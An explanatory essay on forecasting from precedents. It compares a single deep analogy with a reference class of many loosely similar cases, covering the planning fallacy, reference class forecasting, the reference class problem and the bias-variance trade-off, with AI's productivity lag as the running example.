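# One close precedent or many loose ones: deep analogies and reference classes in reasoning about AI

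## What is the difference between one close precedent and a reference class?

Reasoning from precedent means using the outcomes of past cases to predict the outcome of a new one. People who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily because many of the effects they care about can't be measured yet. Some choose one past episode that looks close to the AI question and study it in depth. Others collect many episodes that are each only loosely similar and use the average and spread of their outcomes.

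Suppose two people want to forecast how long AI will take to raise productivity across a whole economy. The first studies the electrification of factories. She wants to know how many years passed before owners got more output from electric motors, what they had to rebuild first, and whether a firm that adopts AI faces the same obstacles. The second lists every technology he can find dates for, including steam engines, railways, telephones and computers, and records the number of years between each one's first commercial use and a visible rise in productivity. He uses the median as his forecast and the spread to estimate how wrong he may be. He can do this without knowing what caused any of the delays, while she knows what caused the delay in her case but has no other cases to show how much delays vary.

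The *target* is the new case, here AI's effect on productivity. A *precedent* is a past case whose outcome someone uses to predict the target. The student of electrification offers a *deep single analogy*, a prediction based on one precedent studied in detail. Her colleague has assembled a *reference class*, a set of past cases that he treats as similar enough to the target to count or average their outcomes. The *base rate* of an outcome is the share of cases in the class that had it. If five of his twenty technologies took more than forty years, the base rate of a lag that long is 25%.

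Two further terms come from psychology. An *inside view* is a prediction based on the particulars of the target and a story of how it will unfold, while an *outside view* is based on the outcomes of similar past cases. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, made the distinction between "singular" and "distributional" information. For a publisher considering a new novel, its author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional. People have since used "outside view" much more broadly, which the essay *The Outside View's Domain* parodies with a Plato who argues from sleep and waking to life and death.

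### Kahneman's curriculum project

*Beware the 'inside view'* traces the distinction to a mistake of Kahneman's own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long they would need to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months.

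He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how much longer other teams building a curriculum from scratch had needed from the same point. Fox realised that about 40% of them had never finished. The finished ones he could think of had all taken between seven and ten years. He rated the present team a little below average. The team carried on anyway and completed the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it.

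Fox's written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the record of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast. Like his colleagues, he had reasoned from the plan and from the pace of the chapters already written, which turned out to be the easy ones. Nobody could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed. Kahneman and Tversky explain that such forecasts err toward optimism because a plan succeeds on time only if nothing goes wrong, and although each mishap is unlikely, the chance of at least one may be large. With ten independent hazards that each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that none occurs is only 35%.

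The story is weak evidence for the outside view. The base rate came from one man's memory, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast "surely a fluke" that should not count in the outside view's favour. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives a roughly correct estimate and can show that an inside view is far off. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues more generally that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past.

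### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned the outside view into a routine that a planning office can follow. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
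3. Compare the target with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For British road schemes the class held 172 completed projects. In 40% of them the cost overran the budget by 10% or less, and in 80% by 32% or less. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32% to the initial estimate, so that a £100 million motorway becomes a £132 million one. If even odds will do, the addition is 15%. Other kinds of project have worse records and need larger additions, all in constant prices:

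| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Addition for a 50% chance of staying in budget | Addition for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

The planner does not try to predict strikes or bad ground. In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the figures to a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Using the rail additions instead, Arup got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. This illustrates the procedure well but doesn't test it, because nobody had built the line yet.

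Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a fuller version in 1977 that also uses what the expert knows about the target. After choosing a class and estimating its distribution, the expert makes an intuitive estimate and judges how predictable such outcomes are. The less predictable they are, the further the expert moves the estimate towards the class average. Suppose books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor who can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time expects a new one to sell 12,000. An index of predictability, running from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect foresight, is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If she could only guess, she should forecast 4,000 for every book, however much she liked it. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

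### The evidence that made the method respected

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, supplied much of the early experimental evidence for the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to believe their own project will go to plan even though they know similar projects ran late. They asked 37 psychology students near the end of an honours thesis when they would submit. Those who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. About half of the students missed even the date they had predicted for the case where everything went as badly as it possibly could. When other students thought aloud while predicting, 74% of their thoughts were about how the task would go and 7% were about past experience.

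Their fourth study comes closest to a test of the outside view. The researchers gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment due in one or two weeks. One group simply predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how they had done with similar assignments. A third group recalled those experiences and also had to connect them to the present task, by working out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and describing how that might happen. The share of students who finished by their predicted date was 29.3% in the first group, 38.1% in the second and 60% in the third. The third group's predictions were barely optimistic on average.

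But that group's forecasts were no more accurate, missing by 1.9 days on average, against 1.8 for students who had no prompting. Their errors fell on both sides of the actual times instead of mostly on one. Using the base rate mechanically would not have helped these students either. They remembered usually finishing about one day before a deadline, but this time they finished around four days before it, so a forecast copied from the past would have been about three days too pessimistic. In a fifth study, observers who predicted other people's completion times drew more on past experience, and they overestimated those times.

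Flyvbjerg's data are on a much larger scale but have a similar limit. Forecasts of construction cost did not improve over 70 years of records, and they tended to be too low, whereas poor data or poor models would have produced errors centred on zero. Adding a standard amount to each forecast corrects this bias, but it doesn't help predict which railway will overrun by 10% and which by 80%. Flyvbjerg also attributes part of the overrun to promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval, so the correction partly offsets this deliberate understatement. An honest forecaster may have less to gain from it.

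The method spread anyway. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, and by then the UK Department for Transport had begun requiring local authorities to apply the additions when they sought funds. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the other places where planners have used it.

### Two distinctions that people run together

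In all of this the inside view loses to a count of many past cases. Two things change at once in that comparison. The forecaster stops looking at the target and looks at the past, and she also stops studying one case and starts counting several. Much of the literature treats these as a single move. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, for instance, keep the name "outside view" for forming a reference class, and set it against the use of a few familiar analogies, although a forecaster who uses a few analogies is also looking at the past. It helps to pull the two apart:

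| | Evidence from the target itself | Evidence from past cases |
|---|---|---|
| **One case, studied in detail** | Inside view: the curriculum team's plan for its own book | Deep single analogy: factory electrification as a guide to AI |
| **Many observations, counted or averaged** | Trend extrapolation: a country's productivity figures, carried forward | Reference class: Fox's other teams, or the 172 roads |

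*Trend extrapolation*, which continues a quantity's own past series, is in the same column as the inside view because its numbers come from the target. Flyvbjerg also counts extrapolating current trends as a habit of the inside view. A deep single analogy is harder to classify. It has the main strength of the outside view, since it draws on a past case whose outcome, including any mishaps, is known. Yet the reasoner still works from detail and a causal story, as the curriculum team did, and can be misled by both.

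The curriculum story gives some idea of how much each move contributes. If Fox had described only one other team, and that team had finished, it would have taken at least seven years, which is enough to discredit the two-year estimate. Most of the correction to the project's estimated length therefore came from looking at any other team at all. But one team could not have supplied the 40% chance of never finishing, because a single case doesn't provide a failure rate or a range of outcomes. If Fox had picked a team that gave up, the lesson would have been different again.

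A single case can also seem safe only because nothing has gone wrong there yet. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, based on one precedent, the British port of Milford Haven, which officials judged the most comparable site. They looked at no others. Two critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Green and Armstrong suspect that people often find an analogy that supports their forecast and then stop searching.

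A single precedent can also make people overconfident, because there are no other cases to conflict with it. Kahneman and Tversky found a similar effect when they asked people to predict students' class standing from freshman grades. People made essentially the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but they were much more confident in the prediction from the single grade.

Neither Buehler and colleagues nor Flyvbjerg compared a reference class with a single well-studied precedent, so their results don't show which works better.

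### Theses, roads and AI

The early evidence comes from similar tasks repeated many times. Students hand in assignments every few weeks, and a transport ministry can look up what its last hundred roads cost. Where such records exist, the case for using them is strong. The essay *Planning Fallacy* urges readers to accept an estimate based on past projects, however hideous it sounds, but only if the new task is broadly similar to those projects.

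Questions about AI often fail that condition. Kahneman and Tversky, who founded the method, set apart problems that are "essentially unique", for which hardly any distributional information exists and the expert has to rely on the particulars. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, both of which are questions about how a technology will develop. They put weather forecasters at the other extreme. Forecasters' stated confidence closely matched their results because the same patterns recur and the outcome is known the next day. Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the organisation but use well-known technology, and he grants that the right class is harder to choose when the technology is unfamiliar. AI is unfamiliar technology, and its effect on a whole economy is new to everyone.

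*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that an outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, but treats such cases as very few. Kahneman and Tversky argue that a fallible forecaster can catch the rare exception only by wrongly calling many ordinary cases exceptional, and that in most situations the errors outweigh the benefit. This is sound advice for a publisher making forecasts for many novels, but it is less reassuring when there is only one forecast to make and the dispute is about whether this case is the exception.

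Their partial remedy was to compare a different quantity. The costs of development projects in different industries may not be comparable, but their percentage overruns are comparable enough. The reasoner with the table of technologies has done something similar by recording lags in years, so that he can compare steam engines with computers. He still has only twenty technologies, compared with Flyvbjerg's 172 roads, and he chose every technology himself.

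## Is choosing a reference class a judgement of similarity?

The forecaster with twenty technologies had to decide what belonged on his list before he could count anything. If he drops the telephone, or adds fertiliser and container shipping, his median lag may change by years, and he can't work out from the dates which list to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Any case belongs to many classes at once, and the base rates in those classes usually differ.

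John Venn, an English logician, raised the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He asked how likely John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, was to live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to two groups, so an insurer could count how many Englishmen of fifty reach that age or how many consumptives do. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, named the problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949).

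### One patient, three base rates

*On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) describes a patient, Mary, who asks her physician how likely an operation is to succeed. The physician is uneasy about quoting a success rate because earlier patients differed from Mary in age, weight and blood pressure, and the rate depends on which of them the physician counts.

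Some invented numbers show how much can turn on this. Suppose that Mary is under 40 and has diabetes, and that the physician has records of 200 earlier operations:

| Class that Mary belongs to | Patients | Successes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Patients under 40 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Patients with diabetes | 40 | 20 | 50% |

All three rates are correct. Only four of the earlier patients were both under 40 and diabetic, and the operation succeeded for three of them.

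In court, the people who propose a reference class have a stake in the outcome. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her background risk look small, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. A jury would reject a class of women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive a red sedan, but both sides will propose classes that sound reasonable. Using everything known about the plaintiff doesn't help either, because it leaves her as the only member of the class.

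### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Mary's narrowest class is the young diabetics, but four patients are too few for reliable statistics. With three successes in four, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The next broader classes are the under-40s and the diabetics. Neither contains the other, so the rule gives no way to choose between them, and their base rates are 40 percentage points apart.

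Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, repeats an older example of the same problem. Suppose 99% of Texans are millionaires and 1% of philosophers are, but nobody has counted the millionaires among Texan philosophers. We want to know how likely it is that Jones, a Texan philosopher, is a millionaire. Franklin calls this problem unsolved. He thinks any combination of the two conflicting figures is unreliable, even if it happens to be correct. He also adds a condition to Reichenbach's rule, that nobody should narrow a class by a feature irrelevant to the outcome.

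Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, built that condition into a rule in the early 1970s. He recommended using the broadest *homogeneous* class. A class A is homogeneous for an outcome B if no further feature C divides it into parts with different base rates, so that P(B | A and C) = P(B | A) for every admissible C. In one of his examples, a man takes his wife's contraceptive pills and doesn't become pregnant. The right class for him is men, because the pills don't change his chance of pregnancy. In Mary's case, the class of all patients isn't homogeneous, because age and diabetes both divide it.

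The difficulty is the word "every". *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that, with finite data and computation, nobody can find, or even verify, a condition on all possible ways of dividing the data. Mary's records are a small example. If the under-40s are homogeneous, diabetes makes no difference among them and her chance is 90%. If the diabetics are homogeneous, age makes no difference among them and her chance is 50%. At least one of the two groups is therefore not homogeneous. Only the four young diabetics could show which, and they provide little evidence. Three of the four were successes, which has a probability of 29% if the true rate is 90% and 25% if it is 50%.

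Cheng turned to statistics for a rule that a court could apply. Suppose someone wants to predict students' grades from their hours of study and has a scatter of points. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A curve with many bends passes closer to the points but follows their random noise, so it predicts new students badly. Cheng argues that a class defined by too many features is like the curve with too many bends, and that too broad a class is like a line that is too straight. Statisticians already have criteria for trading fit against complexity. A common one, the Akaike information criterion, is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities estimated from the data and L is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. A lower score is better. For Mary's records it comes out as follows:

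| How the physician sorts the patients | Rates to estimate | Score | Estimate for Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 1 | 246.3 | 70% |
| By diabetes | 2 | 239.4 | 50% |
| By age | 2 | 233.7 | 90% |
| By both | 4 | 231.7 | 75% |

If one side proposes sorting patients by age and the other by diabetes, age scores better and Mary's estimated chance is 90%. Cheng claims only to settle comparisons like this one. He concedes that nobody knows how to find the single best model, but argues that a court only has to decide which of two proposed classes is better. If somebody then proposes sorting by both features, that scheme scores better still, and Mary's estimated chance drops to 75%, based on four patients. The score depends on how well a scheme sorts all 200 patients, 196 of whom are not young diabetics, so a good score is a weak reason to trust the estimate for Mary.

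Franklin doubts that the criterion has a firm theoretical basis. He prefers the simpler method of finding the features that correlate with the outcome and taking the class of cases that share all of them. This works well when the class is large, but for Mary it leads back to the four young diabetics. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* warns that such criteria can mislead when people construct their models after seeing the data, or freely add candidates. This matters in any adversarial setting, because a lawyer who tries enough features will find a class that suits her client and also scores well.

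### A problem for every account of probability

All these rules treat a probability as a frequency in some class. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that treating it as something else doesn't avoid the problem. Philosophers who take a probability to be a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, still have to say whether the set-up includes Mary's surgeon and her blood sugar. The classical account divides the number of favourable possibilities by the number of all equally possible ones, so its answer depends on how one splits up the possibilities. On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, so it varies with the evidence one includes.

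The remaining interpretation treats probabilities as degrees of belief. If it permits any consistent set of beliefs, it has no reference class problem, but Hájek objects that such a theory gives no reason to let probabilities guide action. If it requires beliefs to fit the evidence, the believer has to decide which past cases to fit them to, which is the reference class problem again. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that calling a probability a credence doesn't solve anything until one knows which objective considerations should constrain it.

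Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. Mary has one chance of success given that she is under 40 and another given that she is diabetic, but she has no unconditional chance of success. He thinks this removes the puzzle about what probabilities are, but concedes that it doesn't settle which one she should act on. Forecasters face the same question, even if they count no past cases and report 30% on a hunch.

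### Both methods as choices of weights

Work on decision making by analogy offers a way to put the two methods into one formula. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed a theory in which people judge an act by how it turned out in past cases, giving each result more weight the more similar the past case is to the present problem. For forecasting, the corresponding rule is *similarity weighting*, an average of past outcomes:

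estimate = Σ s(i)·y(i) / Σ s(i)

Here y(i) is the outcome of past case i, and s(i) is that case's similarity to the target. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether Mary's operation succeeds, y(i) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the estimate is a probability.

If every patient gets s = 1, the formula gives the base rate for all 200, which is 70%. Setting s to 1 for the under-40s and 0 for everyone else gives 90%, and doing the same for the diabetics gives 50%. A reference class is a similarity judgement with only two grades, because it treats everyone inside the class as equally similar to the target and everyone outside it as not similar at all. A deep single analogy puts all the weight on one case. The student of electrification sets s to 1 for electrification and 0 for steam, railways and the rest, and the formula gives the lag seen in factories. The formula doesn't capture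 the adjustment she will probably make for what she knows about AI. But her colleague makes the same kind of judgement when he gives equal weight to twenty technologies and none to the thousands he leaves out.

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, in *Empirical Similarity*, stress that there is a continuum between these extremes. The physician could give full weight to patients who match Mary on both age and diabetes, half weight to those who match on one, and a tenth to the rest, which gives an estimate of 71%. If she cuts the weight for a match on diabetes alone to 0.2, the estimate rises to 77%. If she makes that cut to the weight for a match on age alone instead, it falls to 65%. She includes patients who don't match at all because close matches are scarce, and how much to rely on them is a statistical question about using few cases or many.

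Even the simplest base rate depends on choosing which cases count as similar. No two cars or coin tosses are exactly alike, and Gilboa and colleagues conclude that "it is a judgment of similarity that allows the frequentist approach to be used". People overlook this judgement with coin tosses only because everyone makes the same one.

### Similar in what respect?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that calling things similar explains very little. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argued that any two things are alike in countless ways and unlike in countless others, so calling them similar means nothing until one says which respects count. In his example, people at an airport group the same luggage differently, though all of them sort by similarity, because a bystander may look at shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about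 destination and owner.

Applied to the formula, the objection is that anyone can set s as they like. AI resembles electricity because it has uses across the whole economy, and it resembles a new drug because regulators may delay it. Deciding which resemblance matters for the lag in productivity requires some theory of what causes the lag.

Gilboa and colleagues partly answer this by learning the weights from the records. They describe each case by a list of characteristics and give each characteristic a weight. The similarity between two cases falls exponentially with the weighted distance between them. They predict each past case from all the others and choose the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. If diabetes hardly affects how operations turn out, its weight will be close to zero. Mary would need a statistician to set this up, but she wouldn't need a physician to judge which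 patients are like her.

The answer is only partial because the procedure can weigh only the characteristics that somebody thought to record. It also needs many cases and can't follow a trend. If the success rate was 10% at a dose of one unit, 20% at two, 30% at three and 40% at four, most people would guess 50% at five, but a weighted average of past outcomes can't exceed 40%. Gilboa and colleagues also exclude events that influence one another, such as wars in the Middle East, where each war changes the chances of the next. The twenty technologies aren't fully independent either, since computers run on electricity and couldn't have spread before it.

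A forecaster may not have the theory of causes that Goodman's objection calls for until after the forecast is due. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, asks which reference class a forecaster should have used for COVID-19 in mid-March 2020. The obvious class, infectious diseases that had emerged over the previous decade, was clearly wrong. In retrospect the best class was diseases whose spread depends on control measures, but identifying it required an epidemiological model. Forecasts of how well the United States would respond had the same problem, because the available index was based on earlier data and left out the ways in which political institutions might fail. Manheim, a superforecaster (a person selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), sums this up as "Models induce reference classes".

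His less dramatic examples show the dependence more clearly. To estimate how long Kim Jong-un will live, a demographer might start from male life expectancy in North Korea, which is 68. A family historian would note that his father died at 70, his grandfather at 82 and his brother at 46. A political scientist would want dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, a class with only one member. In the comments, a reader suggests giving each class a weight. Manheim replies that weights are better than nothing but that a good causal model comes first, and that the choice of class matters much less once a forecaster has one. If he is right, using a reference class doesn't remove the need for an inside view, at least on hard questions.

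### Can the judgement be made in the open?

Defenders of reference classes can accept most of this and still prefer them, because a forecaster can write down the criteria for membership before looking at the outcomes, publish those criteria, and check how well the resulting classes would have predicted past cases. People who argue from one striking precedent rarely do any of these things.

British transport planning shows what the first two steps achieve. *Reference class forecasting* records that the UK Department for Transport issued the method as official guidance in June 2004, four months before Ove Arup applied the figures to the Edinburgh tram. Arup therefore didn't assemble a class to suit the tram, but it still had to decide that a tram is a railway. If it had used the additions for roads instead, its two estimates would have been £293 million and £337 million, each more than £60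 million lower. Treating a tram as rail seems the better choice, but it is a judgement about similarity. Publishing the guidance lets anyone see that judgement and calculate its effect on the estimates.

Setting the criteria in advance also answers the objection about building models after seeing the data. A promoter who can choose among fifty classes after seeing the outcomes can nearly always find a reassuring one. Fixing the class first removes most of that freedom, though most people who write about technology already know the history and can't entirely forget it while drafting the criteria.

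Testing a judgement of similarity does more than publishing it, because a test can show that it was wrong. The usual method is cross-validation, which Franklin describes for curve fitting. It leaves out one case, predicts it from the others, and repeats this for every case. If a narrow class of urban rail schemes predicts the omitted schemes better than a broad class of all construction, that is evidence for the narrow class. Someone who believes in close analogies could also use this method, by predicting every past case from its single nearest neighbour and publishing the errors. Either approach needs a stated rule and enough cases to test it on. A reference class comes with some cases by definition, whereas someone relying on one precedent would have to collect more.

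A good test record may be only weak evidence about the next case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. A transport ministry makes many predictions, so it can be wrong about trams and still do well over a hundred projects, and it will see its errors in time to revise its reference classes.

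Many of the reference classes that people use in argument therefore do hide a judgement, but a class with published criteria and a tested record does not. Somebody still has to decide that the target belongs in that class. The forecaster with twenty technologies could publish his definition of a technology, predict each one's lag from the other nineteen, and report a typical error of, say, fifteen years. That error would be a useful measure of how well his list predicts the lags of steam engines and telephones, but he would still need a reason to think that AI belongs on it.

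## When does one close case beat many distant ones?

Suppose the forecaster with twenty technologies does have such a reason, and he and the student of electrification agree that electrification resembles AI more than anything else on his list. They may still disagree about whether to forecast from electrification alone. Electrification happened only once, and a war, a patent dispute or bad management could have made its lag unusually long or short. Averaging over many technologies smooths out such accidents, but most of those technologies are less like AI. Statisticians call this a trade-off between *bias*, the systematic error from using cases that differ from the target, and *variance*, the error from the accidents of the few cases used.

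### The expected error of each method

Write the outcome of past case i as

y(i) = t + b(i) + e(i)

Here t is AI's lag in years, which the forecaster wants to estimate. The bias b(i) is how many years case i's lag tends to differ from AI's because the technologies differ. The noise e(i) is the effect of accidents. It averages zero across imaginary reruns of history and has variance σ², so σ is the typical size of this effect in years.

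A forecaster who copies one case is wrong by b + e. The square of that is b² + 2be + e². Across the imaginary reruns, the middle term averages zero and e² averages σ², which leaves

expected squared error of one case = b² + σ²

A forecaster who averages k cases is wrong by the mean of their biases plus the mean of their noise. If the accidents are independent, their sum has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so

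expected squared error of k cases = (mean b)² + σ²/k

Averaging therefore shrinks the noise and does nothing to the mean bias.

Suppose σ is 10 years, electrification has a bias of 2 years, and ten more distant technologies have a mean bias of 8 years. The expected squared error is 4 + 100 = 104 for electrification alone and 64 + 10 = 74 for the ten. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 10.2 and 8.6 years, so the ten distant cases have the smaller error even though their mean bias is four times as large.

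AI's own history will also have accidents that neither forecaster can predict. If they are as large as those in the past cases, they add another 100 to both totals, and the typical errors become 14.3 and 13.2 years. The forecast from the ten cases is still more accurate, but only by about a year.

The result depends heavily on σ:

| Typical size of accidents (σ) | One close case | Ten distant cases |
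|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 29 | 66.5 |
| 10 years | 104 | 74 |
| 20 years | 404 | 104 |

The two methods tie when σ is about 8.2 years. Two people could agree on how similar each case is and still prefer different methods, because one thinks economic forces largely determine how long a technology takes and the other thinks it is mostly luck. Arguments over whether AI is "really like" electricity rarely address this disagreement.

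### Biases that cancel and cases that copy one another

The average of the ten distant technologies was fairly biased because their individual biases tended to have the same sign. If five of them overstated AI's lag by 8 years and the other five understated it by 8, the mean bias would be zero and the expected squared error would fall from 74 to 10, although no single case would be any closer to AI. If all of them overstate the lag by 8 years, adding more cases hardly helps, and even a thousand would leave an expected squared error of 64.1.

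A list of only old technologies could have this fault if slow communications delayed all of them. The forecaster would then gain more from adding a few cases that are probably biased in the other direction than from adding fifty more old ones. This requires guessing the direction of each bias, but not its exact size.

Meteorologists have long searched their records for days that resemble today. They also apply the idea of cancelling differences by combining several past weather patterns into an artificial one that resembles the present pattern more closely than any real one does. These constructed analogues have clearly beaten natural ones in at least one application, working out surface weather in the United States from air pressure patterns higher up.

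The formula for k cases also assumed that their accidents were independent. An economic depression may delay several technologies at once, and several dates on a list may come from one historian's mistaken estimate. If the noise in any two cases has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum gains k(k − 1) extra terms of ρσ² each, and the formula becomes

expected squared error of k cases = (mean b)² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

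With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the ten distant cases have an error of 64 + 55 = 119, which is now larger than electrification's 104. Ten cases then reduce the noise only as much as about 1.8 independent ones would, and even an unlimited number could do no better than two independent ones, so a long list can give false confidence. The two methods tie when ρ is one third.

Shared conditions do less harm if the target shares them too. If a company's last ten software projects all ran late because of the same understaffed testing team, and that team will test the next project, the shared delay is a useful guide. The formula counts that delay as error because it assumes that whatever affected the past cases will not affect the target.

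### What more study can and can't fix

The student of electrification might object that she doesn't simply copy the lag from her precedent, but adjusts it for the differences between factories then and firms now. If she works out that electrification's bias is exactly 2 years and subtracts it, her expected squared error falls only from 104 to 100, because nearly all of it came from noise. Her colleague could gain more from a much rougher correction. If he realises that the lags of his ten technologies are too long on average and takes off 3 years, his mean bias falls from 8 to 5 and his expected squared error from 74 to 35.

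Her better reply is that close study also reveals chance events. She may find that a wartime shortage of motors delayed factories and subtract the years of delay. If such corrections removed half of the noise variance as well as the bias, her error would be 50, lower than her colleague's uncorrected 74.

But to say how long the shortage delayed electrification, she has to know how long electrification would have taken without it, and the record contains only the history with the shortage. She could compare factories that suffered from it with factories that didn't, or one country with another, but then she is no longer relying on a single case. Many other accidents leave no trace. So however well she knows this one history, her forecast still contains the noise she can't remove.

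### The best number may lie in between

Neither extreme has to be the best choice. Rank the past cases from closest to most distant, and suppose that their biases are 2, 4, 6, 8 years and so on, all in the same direction. With σ = 10 and independent noise, the expected squared error is:

| Closest cases averaged | From bias | From noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| 2 | 9 | 50 | 59 |
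| 3 | 16 | 33 | 49 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 49 | 17 | 66 |
| 10 | 121 | 10 | 131 |

Here, using one case gives a smaller error than averaging ten, but averaging any number from two to eight gives a smaller error still. Adding the second case reduces the error most, because it halves the noise and adds little bias. The similarity-weighted average also balances noise against bias, but it gives less similar cases gradually less weight instead of stopping at a fixed number.

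These biases are invented. A forecaster who doesn't know the real ones can't calculate the best number, but with enough data can find it by trial and error.

### Ninety companies

Company accounts supply that much data. In *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Easton, Kapons and colleagues (2021) forecast a company's earnings from what similar companies went on to earn. They first divide each company's earnings by its stock-market value so that large and small companies are comparable. Then they search ten years of earlier records for the k companies whose recent earnings followed the most similar path, and use the median of what those companies earned the following year as the forecast.

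They chose k, the number of neighbours, by trying every multiple of ten from 10 to 200 on 55,905 company-years of data up to 1995. They also tried matching on one to five years of past earnings. Ninety neighbours and two years of earnings worked best. In a separate test on 62,710 company-years from 1998 to 2018, the forecasts missed by 6.8% of market value on average and were more accurate than both a forecast of unchanged earnings and several established regression models.

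Ninety is an approximate figure. Beyond it, adding more neighbours brought no statistically significant improvement, so the curve had flattened out rather than turned upward as in the table. The smallest k that Easton and colleagues tried was ten, so their results show that dozens of close cases beat ten, but not by how much either would beat one.

The results show that the cases have to be similar. When the researchers used all companies from the previous ten years instead of the nearest 90, the average error rose above 10% of market value. Randomly chosen companies did no better, however many they used. The most accurate forecasts therefore used only a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of cases available.

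The result most relevant to deep single analogies is that, past a point, matching on more details about each firm made forecasts worse. Matching on three or more years of earnings gave worse forecasts than matching on two. Adding one or two further measures, such as total assets, made little difference, and adding more made the forecasts worse. Easton and colleagues write that "learning more about a firm is less important than learning about more firms". Each added feature is one more thing the neighbours have to match on, so they match less well on the features that matter most. Mathematicians call this the *curse of dimensionality*.

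A historian could fairly object that this doesn't test her method, because the distance formula gave each feature equal influence, whereas she would use her understanding of causes to decide which ones matter. The formula's choices should still worry anyone who picks precedents by eye. On average, only 16% of the neighbours were in the same broad industry as the target, and they typically came from more than five years earlier. Regression models fitted only to companies in the same industry forecast less accurately, even though most people looking for a comparable company would have started with its current competitors.

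The published version of the paper, *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (2024), compares the method with professional analysts, who follow a limited number of companies in detail. The analysts were more accurate one year ahead, but the method was more accurate two and three years ahead. One plausible explanation is that knowledge of a company's current orders and plans helps for a year or so and then goes out of date. Questions about AI usually look further ahead than that. However, the study compares a reference class with an inside view, since the analysts study the target itself instead of one close precedent.

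Having many neighbours also helped in a way the error formulas leave out. The forecast tended to be less accurate when the 90 companies' later earnings varied widely, so a wide spread was a warning of likely error.

Most forecasters have far fewer cases. Software engineers who estimate costs by analogy find the few finished projects closest in size and purpose and average the effort they took. A company with thirty finished projects on file can't use 90, as Easton and colleagues did. Even its tenth closest project may be a quite different program, so it has good reason to stop at a handful, as in the table above.

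### How long a close match takes to appear

Weather forecasters have tried to predict from a single close precedent by searching past records for a day when the atmosphere looked as it does today, and assuming that the weather will develop as it did then. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz looked for such matches in five years of twice-daily measurements, or about 3,650 states of the atmosphere. He described each state by the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere, and found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

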